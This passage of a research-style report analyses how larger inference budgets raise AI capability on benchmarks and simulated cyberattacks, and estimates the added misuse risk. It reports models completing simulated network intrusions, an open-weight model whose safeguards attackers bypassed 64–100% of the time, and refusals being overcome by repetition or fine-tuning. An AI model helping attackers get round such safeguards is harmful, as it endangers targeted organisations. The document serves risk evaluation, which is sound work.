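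McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether the same total budget works better as one long run or as ten shorter ones. The ten runs count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

| Test | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
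| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

Tasks that involve tools need long runs, because a run that stops after a few hundred thousand tokens may not have finished the work. On a Terminal-Bench task, one long attempt works better than several shorter ones when the total budget is below about five million tokens. For the newest models, splitting the full budget of ten million tokens sometimes lowered performance too. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer FrontierMath problems in ten runs of a million tokens each than in one run of ten million.

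The HealthBench figure is doubtful because the small model that graded the answers made large errors, which McFadyen and colleagues found by comparing it with two stronger graders. They argue that these errors cancel out because the scores were about as often too low as too high, but this is true of an average, not of the best of several scores. Ten runs count as a success if the best of them scores above a threshold, and the best score is often one that the grader set too high. The grader overrated 17% of the answers by more than 0.2 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. If its errors were independent, ten answers would have an 84% chance of including at least one such error. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the 19-point gain there is much more reliable.

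### What improved between generations

A newer model can do better at a large budget because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects. In their terms, a model's reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, and its reliability is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty.

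| Test | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Security puzzles | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

These improvements can either reduce or increase the value of a larger budget. A model that needs a quarter as many tokens for a familiar puzzle will more often finish within the default budget, so extra tokens add less. A model that can now solve harder puzzles may need a large budget to do so, and it therefore gains more from that budget. Both happened on the security puzzles within a year.

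Reach and reliability overlap. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs, so the task will usually count as out of reach. If training raises the success rate to 50%, that chance rises to 81%. An increase in reach may therefore mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that a rare success has become a common one, as in the experiments on reinforcement learning.

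Newer models also gained more from larger token budgets on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget at which it first solved 5% of tasks to the point where its score levelled off. On the security puzzles, the newer of two models almost always gained more. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, which would happen about 7% of the time if release date made no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, gains had little or no relation to release date.

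AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Security tasks

The clearest evidence that recent models can use very large budgets comes from computer security. In joint work with the security company Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but newer ones kept improving for longer as budgets grew. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

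In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, and each doubling requires as many extra tokens as the entire budget before it.

AISI and Irregular caution that they made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. They also note that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit from larger budgets in the same way.

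AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the best current models' 80% horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rises from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

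The 14-hour estimate involves some extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit in that earlier analysis to make models comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

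Larger budgets also make progress look faster. AISI had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Both the 4.7-month and the 67-to-91-day figures use 2.5 million tokens, so the drop between them comes mostly from looking at a later period, in which stronger models appeared.

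Larger budgets may matter mainly because long tasks take many tokens. For 78 of its own security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it. One-minute tasks needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and AISI's trend puts a week of work in the billions. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with task length to this power, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times. The figures agree better if the exponent describes how task length grows with tokens. The rise from 2 to 14 hours also fits this reading, since twenty times the tokens gave seven times the length, an exponent of about 0.65.

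A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops models partway through long tasks, and part of the rise to 14 hours comes from letting them finish. This resembles Redwood Research's point that larger tasks use more compute even if the model puts no more effort into each step. If an ordinary product lets a model work until it finishes, its users already get much of the longer horizon by default. In that case, the gap between 2 and 14 hours reflects the test's restrictive limit more than the effect of an unusually large budget.

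AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI expects budgets above 100 million tokens to improve results further. However, both simulations are easier than many real attacks because the networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access to them.

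### Open mathematical problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so there was almost no doubt about what counted as success. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

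A pricing mistake in that run gave an early indication of what a larger budget would add. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third conjecture for $405, which they excluded from the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. The same 68 attempts therefore produced two solutions at $300 and three at around $550. Astra might have worked differently if the scaffold had shown its true budget, because when it had really spent $300, the scaffold still showed about $140 left.

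Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the scaffold, and the total rose to five.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt, so repeating them added nothing. It solved the other three only in some attempts, so repetition made a solution more likely. Because each of those solutions cost at least $300, a user who stopped every attempt at $300 might have solved none of the three, even after many attempts.

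Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. Its average success rate on these conjectures is therefore probably below 2% per attempt, although three attempts are too few to establish much about any one conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

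Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps these attempts separate from the official score because budgets, scaffolds and the number of attempts varied from problem to problem. The attempts show that some problems became solvable with more compute, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much a given increase in compute helps, or show that the remaining conjectures were beyond AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from any source, 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

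### A better score with less compute

GPT-6 Astra has two widely quoted scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the lower score cost about $26,000 and the higher one about $19,000, so a larger budget does not explain the difference.

The two scores come from different scaffolds. ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The scores also come from different reasoning settings, so a fairer comparison uses the same setting for both.

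| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

At the maximum setting, changing the scaffold added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Where both scaffolds solved a game at the same setting, the one with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens. A model that loses its earlier findings has to work them out again, which uses up its token budget without bringing it closer to a solution.

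OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the scaffold dropped the oldest part of the record, the model lost its early observations. Condensing the record instead gave a higher score with fewer output tokens.

A model may therefore still have room to improve when its curve is flat under one scaffold, and something other than compute may explain a jump between two published scores. McFadyen and colleagues reduced this problem by using one scaffold for all six models in the main experiment. But that scaffold may suit a newer model better, for example because the model writes better summaries of its own work. Part of the newer model's larger gain would then come from better memory in long runs.

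### Whether heavier training is the cause

None of the studies directly tested whether better-optimised models gain more from extra compute, although the results might suggest that they do. Testing this would require varying a model's training while keeping everything else the same, which no study did. Claude Opus 4.6 may differ from Opus 4 in size, data and ability to handle long records, as well as in how much reinforcement learning it received.

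Models trained heavily on similar tasks can evidently gain either a great deal or almost nothing from a larger budget. Developers probably train their models most heavily on software, yet SWE-Bench Pro scores barely rose beyond the upper end of the benchmark's usual budget. Scores on the security puzzles, which draw on many of the same skills and are just as easy to check, rose a great deal.

The length and difficulty of the task seem to matter more. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest puzzles in every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not have raised its success rate. No model has finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million. This fits the idea that training removes the benefit of a larger budget on tasks within a model's range, while a larger budget still helps on longer tasks. But the simulated attack differs from the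 puzzles in more than length, so the comparison can't establish this.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The later version came only a short time after the earlier one, but it did better on the security tests and was the first to complete both simulated attacks. Further training is a plausible explanation, but AISI doesn't report what Anthropic changed. The later version's higher score at a large budget also doesn't show that it gained more from the extra tokens, because it may have been better at every budget.

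## When added capability becomes added risk

Extra compute adds risk only if someone can afford it, can complete the rest of the harmful project, and would not have succeeded without it. A simple expression combines these conditions. For each kind of actor i, let nᵢ be the number of such actors and Dᵢ the damage if one of them succeeds. Let Δpᵢ be the rise in their chance of success when they move from default use to the largest external budget they can afford. Then

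added risk = n₁Δp₁D₁ + n₂Δp₂D₂ + …

with one term for each kind of actor. This is an estimate of H₂ − H₁, the gap in expected harm between large budgets and default use. Success here means completing the whole project, not just the part the model helps with.

These invented figures show how the terms can differ:

| Actors | Number | Compute budget | Rise in chance of success | Damage per success | Added expected damage |
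|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | $50 | 0.1 points | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Criminal groups | 50 | $5,000 | 5 points | $2 million | $5 million |
| Well-funded organisations | 5 | $1 million | 1 point | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The well-funded organisations gain only one point because their own experts could already do most of the work. Individuals gain little because $50 buys few attempts. If compute became a hundred times cheaper and nothing else held individuals back, they would gain five points too and add $5 million.

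*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack scenarios, built from similar factors plus the number of attacks each actor launches in a year. It compares AI-assisted attacks with a baseline of little or no AI use. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected harm, and all the factors contributed to the increase. The simple expression can therefore miss part of the added risk, because it holds the number of actors and the damage fixed. Cheap compute may attract people who otherwise would not have tried, or let a group attack larger targets. An analyst who expects such changes should compare total expected harm before and after.

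The inputs are very uncertain. The nine security experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Expert estimates of the rise in success also tend to cover the whole effect of a model, not just the part due to extra compute. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts put an attacker's chance of creating working malware at 25% without a language model and 40% to 65% with one that could solve essentially all of Cybench. To isolate the effect of extra compute, they would also have to estimate the chance of success with the same model in default use. And if a model needed many attempts per puzzle to reach that score, the estimate would apply only to attackers who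 can also make many attempts.

### What a success costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. At $10 an attempt, the average cost is about $33 when p = 0.3 and $500 when p = 0.02. Unlucky users pay more, and a user who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs to budget for seven attempts ($70) when p = 0.3 and 114 attempts ($1,140) when p = 0.02.

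The user also has to check each attempt. If a check costs v, the expected cost becomes (c + v)/p. Paying an expert $100 to examine each attempt would raise the expected cost from $500 to $5,500, so reducing the cost of checking can save more than reducing the cost of tokens.

In tests by AISI and Irregular, a run at a security puzzle with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

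A larger budget per attempt can raise the cost of each success. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell as budgets grew, because very short runs rarely succeed, then rose as the extra tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens and the longer run costs $10, each success costs an average of $8 with short runs and about $33 with long ones. Someone who can choose among many similar tasks would therefore do better with short runs. But someone who needs one particular task solved may have to pay for long runs, if short ones never solve it.

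According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That median includes many small, cheap models, and individual prices ranged from one cent to $150. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so *The Price of Progress* (2025) multiplies token counts by prices to find what a benchmark run costs.

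Costs on the hardest security tests have not fallen with the median price. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $2.30 per million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, or $0.85 per million. The newer test cost more per token and per run, though the models came from different companies with different prices.

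But the cost of a given task can fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $429, and its successor cut that by about 60%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful runs cost much less with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even assuming the same price per token.

A new capability may therefore start out expensive and become affordable to more people with each new model. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend studying performance at both large budgets, which shows what well-resourced actors could do, and small budgets, which shows what everyone else could do. But $168 would deter few serious attackers, so in computer security the price of compute probably limits risk less than the other conditions do.

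### When another step is the bottleneck

Suppose a harmful project also needs a step that AI does not help with and that succeeds only 5% of the time. Raising the success rate of the AI-assisted step from 0.76 to 0.97 then raises the whole project's chance of success from 3.8% to 4.9%, so a 21-point gain on the test adds about one point to the chance of harm.

That one point still increases expected harm by 28%, the same proportion as on the test, because the difficult step multiplies both figures by the same factor. If success would cause enormous damage, a one-point rise may matter a lot.

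Extra compute adds the most risk when the AI-assisted step was the main obstacle. A hundred attempts can raise a step's chance of success from 2% to 87%. If an actor completes everything else 90% of the time, their chance of overall success then rises from 2% to 78%, but if they complete everything else 5% of the time, it rises only from 0.1% to 4.3%.

CSIS compares an actor's existing resources to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. The same help from a model may therefore be enough for a state laboratory to reach its goal, but not for a novice.

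Irregular's results show a possible bottleneck of this kind. Average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. If an attack needed one success of each type, and the three were independent, its chance of success would have risen from 41% to 52%. Extra compute for the first two could not raise that chance further, because both are already at 100%. Irregular compared two models rather than two compute budgets, and its evasion tasks may not represent real defences, but gains from extra compute are limited in the same way.

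The Zero Energy result also leaves several steps untested. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and Help Net Security adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI lists what a real attacker would still need, including a way into the network and a way to avoid or outpace its defenders (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

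These barriers vary by target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the newest models could probably breach some British organisations unaided. He also thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that this would help only if they reacted in time.

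A bottleneck also gives less protection when an attacker doesn't care which target they breach. At a 3.8% chance of success per target, attacks on a hundred similar organisations would succeed about four times on average, and at 4.9% about five times. The group is at risk even though any one organisation is fairly safe. Cheap compute can therefore add risk by letting attackers try more targets, even when it hardly improves their chance of success against each one. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift, and count it separately from a better chance of success per attack.

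### Fast and slow feedback

In software, a program can test an attempt in seconds at almost no cost, often out of sight of the intended target. In biology, the test may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, uses scarce materials and attracts attention. If only one candidate in fifty works and each test takes two weeks, finding a working one takes nearly two years on average when tests run one at a time. Generating more candidates does not shorten this, so extra compute helps only if it improves the candidates or predicts which ones will fail.

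Laboratory capacity can limit how much extra compute helps. CSIS describes a study in which AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers filtered the candidates by computer, synthesised and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 viable viruses. More compute could easily have produced more candidates, but the laboratory determined how many the team could test. The work also needed expert researchers and specially adapted models, so extra compute would help a well-equipped laboratory far more than a novice.

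Written tests can misrepresent the risk in such fields. In 2025 AISI reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure.

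The trial used models from mid-2025, and its non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also didn't compare ordinary with very large inference budgets, so it is only indirect evidence about the value of extra compute. It does suggest that improvements in written answers may not lead to completed laboratory work.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the delay, because a failed attempt that is discovered can end the project. That risk is often high in biology and low in offline software testing. For an attack on a live, well-monitored network, the risk is closer to that in biology.

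A model can write a thousand versions of a propaganda message at almost no cost, but the only real test is whether an audience responds, and CSIS notes that reaching an audience remains difficult. Computation helps least with nuclear weapons, because it cannot supply enriched uranium or the facilities to process it.

### Who can run many attempts

How much inference compute someone can use depends on their access to the model as well as their money. A developer that hosts its own model can limit how much each account uses, monitor requests and ban users. Repeated attempts at a harmful task also give the developer more chances to detect it. With an open-weight model, users can run as many attempts as their hardware allows, and the developer cannot see those attempts or withdraw the model. According to AISI, users who have a model's parameters can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful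 requests. Repeating a request can also overcome a model's refusals, but this gives access to a capability the model already has, whereas the gains discussed so far come from solving more tasks.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could carry out sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. In simulated tests, attackers could bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its conclusions about the danger deserve some caution, but an independent test by Epoch AI supports the finding on capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each.

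Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. In AISI's security tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of security capability. Across all subjects, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures fit Haigh's expectation that open-weight models will match the Zero Energy results during 2027. Until then, anyone who wants to use such a capability on a large scale has to go through a hosted service, where safeguards apply, although AISI had switched them off for its test.

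People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended setup of 64 or more AI chips and a minimum of eight very powerful ones. On a general capability index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. Users can rent the larger models from hosting companies, but those companies can monitor customers and refuse to serve them. Someone who wants privacy therefore has to spend a lot on hardware or use a weaker model.

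### Whether a weaker open model can catch up

If many attempts with an open model could match a stronger closed one, defenders would have less time than the lag between open and closed models suggests. The difference in price makes this plausible. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek needed no extra attempts and cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

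Results on harder tasks are mixed. On average, GLM-5.2 advanced as quickly as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones, then stalled although it had tokens left. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Using more tokens in the same run did not overcome the problem.

Kimi K3 did better on the same simulation. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest publicly available closed models completed it six or seven times out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent runs would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one run with the best closed model. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about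 45%, so matching the closed model might take anywhere from two runs to several hundred. Against a defended network, an attacker might not get another attempt after a failed run.

On a test of attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious level on any of 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on 20. We can't tell from these results whether Kimi K3 would succeed with more attempts. Repetition may therefore make up for unreliability on a long series of manageable steps, but there is no evidence that it makes up for a missing skill. GLM-5.3 later succeeded against Firefox, which suggests that training a new model can add such a skill within months, though the two tests were different.

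### The objection to marginal reasoning

Critics object that focusing on added risk lets everyone who contributes to a shared danger excuse their own part. If three available models could each enable the same attack, withdrawing any one would change nothing. Each developer can then truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although the attack is possible only because of the three together. An increase can also go unnoticed when it happens in small steps. If every release raises risk by 10% over the one before, each step looks modest, but after 24 releases the risk is almost ten times as high.

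A developer who raises a token limit, a programmer who publishes a better scaffold and a company that rents out chips can each excuse the added risk by saying that the others have already made large inference budgets possible. Critics also make the moral argument that other people's recklessness doesn't give anyone permission to endanger the public.

Defenders of the comparison reply that it is necessary for choosing between safeguards. Suppose a model causes 100 units of expected harm, 90 from default use and 10 from large budgets. Even a perfect limit on budgets would remove only 10 units, while restricting who can use the model could remove far more. If the proportions were reversed, the limit on budgets might be the better choice, and it wouldn't affect ordinary users. The total is 100 in both cases, so it can't guide the decision. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that their framework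 clarifies disputes about misuse, because past studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

The reply justifies making the comparison, but it does not justify releasing a model because the added risk is small. Whether a danger is acceptable depends on its total size, including existing risk. Measuring every release against the same world without AI, the kind of baseline Murray and colleagues use, keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. For the three interchangeable models, an analyst would also have to consider what would happen if all three were unavailable, since removing them one at a time would show no effect.

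## How the marginal risk could be measured

To test whether training reduces the benefit of extra inference compute, researchers would have to vary both on the same tasks. The closest existing study, by McFadyen and colleagues, varied the inference budget and the feedback but not the training, so release date had to serve as a rough proxy for training. Newer models gained less than older ones from resubmitting answers on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, somewhat more on HealthBench, and about the same on SWE-Bench Pro.

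Evaluators already test large budgets, compare runs with and without feedback, and split a fixed budget between several attempts. The study proposed here would add a comparison by running all of these tests, at equal cost, on two versions of one frontier model, saved before and after it trained on the kind of task in question.

### Two checkpoints and five conditions

The researchers would first choose an actor, because actors differ in how much they can spend, what they can check and how many times they can retry. For example, a small criminal group might be able to spend $10 on each task, practise on its own copy of the target and see when an attempt has worked. Default use might be one attempt with standard settings and a limit of $1. The researchers would publish these choices before the first run, so that they couldn't later pick a weak default that made the gain look larger.

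They would then need two checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions such snapshots and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Both should be helpful-only, since repeated attempts might otherwise raise the success rate just by getting past refusals. Ideally, the earlier checkpoint would also receive the same amount of extra training, but on unrelated tasks. Without this, the comparison would mix the effect of practising these tasks with the effect of more training in general.

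Each checkpoint would attempt every task under five conditions:

| Condition | Budget | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Default use | $1 | The starting point |
| One long attempt | $10 | Whether more time helps |
| Independent repetition | $10 | Whether fresh starts help |
| Iteration without feedback | $10 | Whether seeing earlier attempts helps |
| Iteration with feedback | $10 | Whether an outside signal helps |

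The $10 should cover everything the user pays for, including checks. McFadyen and colleagues left the tokens used by model judges out of their budgets, which would favour methods that rely on a judge if the aim were to compare costs. Fixing the cost rather than the number of attempts also matters, because a trained checkpoint may finish sooner and get more attempts for the same money.

The tasks have to be new to both checkpoints. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware without planted flaws. Some require finding a flaw that nobody has reported, so the model can't have memorised a published solution. Irregular sorts the challenges from Easy to Elite, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved an Elite one. AISI also sorts 95 narrow security tasks into four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

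Researchers should rank tasks by difficulty using a measure that is independent of the results being analysed, such as the time a human expert needs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and an analyst labels the tasks it fails on its first attempt as hard. A second attempt will solve about half of those "hard" tasks, so the analyst will see a gain of about 50 percentage points even though all the tasks are equally difficult. McFadyen and colleagues based difficulty on the median success rate of the models they were comparing. This is much less crude than using one attempt, but it still depends on the results.

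With 30 tasks at each of three levels and 50 runs per task in each condition, the four larger conditions would need 36,000 runs across both checkpoints. At $10 each, these runs would cost up to $360,000. Default use would add $9,000. A frontier developer could easily pay this, but few university groups could. University groups could run a smaller version with an open model they train themselves, as Yue and colleagues did when they tracked scores with one and 256 attempts during training.

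### Whether the gain shrinks or grows

The quantity of interest is the interaction between training and budget, which is the gain from the larger budget after training minus the gain before it. A negative value means that training has absorbed some of the benefit of external compute, and a positive value means that training has made external compute more useful. Each way of spending the $10 has its own interaction. These invented results are for one of them:

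| Tasks | Before training: $1 | $10 | Gain | After training: $1 | $10 | Gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 80% | 20 | 90% | 97% | 7 | −13 |
| Medium | 15% | 40% | 25 | 45% | 80% | 35 | +10 |
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 2 | 5% | 10% | 5 | +3 |
| Average | 25.3% | 41.0% | 15.7 | 46.7% | 62.3% | 15.7 | 0 |

Training removed most of the gain from a larger inference budget on easy tasks and increased the gain on the others. These effects cancel out in the average, so the last row would mislead someone who worries mainly about tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

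The answer also depends on the unit used to measure the gain from extra attempts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. The gains are similar in percentage points, at 11.2 and 12.8, but the extra attempts solved 93% of the tasks that Astra had failed at first and only 29% of Sol's. Percentage points are the better unit for estimating risk, because the expression for added risk multiplies the rise in the chance of success by the damage. The share of failures removed is a better measure of whether a model makes good use of extra attempts. Researchers should report both and name the main one in advance.

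Two of Anthropic's models allow a rough comparison of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive security tasks. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, reports that Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5 on two tests of exploiting software flaws when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. We would expect this if training on such tasks made long runs more productive. However, Mythos 5 may differ from Opus 5 in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that the interaction is worth measuring properly.

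An interaction is hard to measure with precision because it combines four success rates, each with its own random error. With 30 tasks and 50 runs per task, the 95% margin of error at one level of difficulty could be as large as 5 percentage points. With the five runs per task that McFadyen and colleagues used, it could reach 16 points, and the study might well miss a true effect of 10 points. These margins cover only variation between runs. Thirty tasks may also be a poor sample of what an attacker would want to do, and more runs on the same tasks wouldn't fix that.

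### What a series of failures rules out

For the hardest tasks, the result may simply be that the model failed every time. If it fails n independent attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate p is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher p, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing nothing but failures. Putting this limit into the formula for pass@k gives an upper limit on someone else's chance of at least one success in k attempts:

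1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failures observed | Upper limit on p | Upper limit for 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |

Thirty failures in thirty attempts don't show that a model can't do a task. At 95% confidence, its success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and at that rate someone with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a hundred further attempts could still be as high as 63%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failures, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker might make, or about 5,800 for an attacker with a hundred attempts. At $10 per run, that would cost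 $58,000 for a single task.

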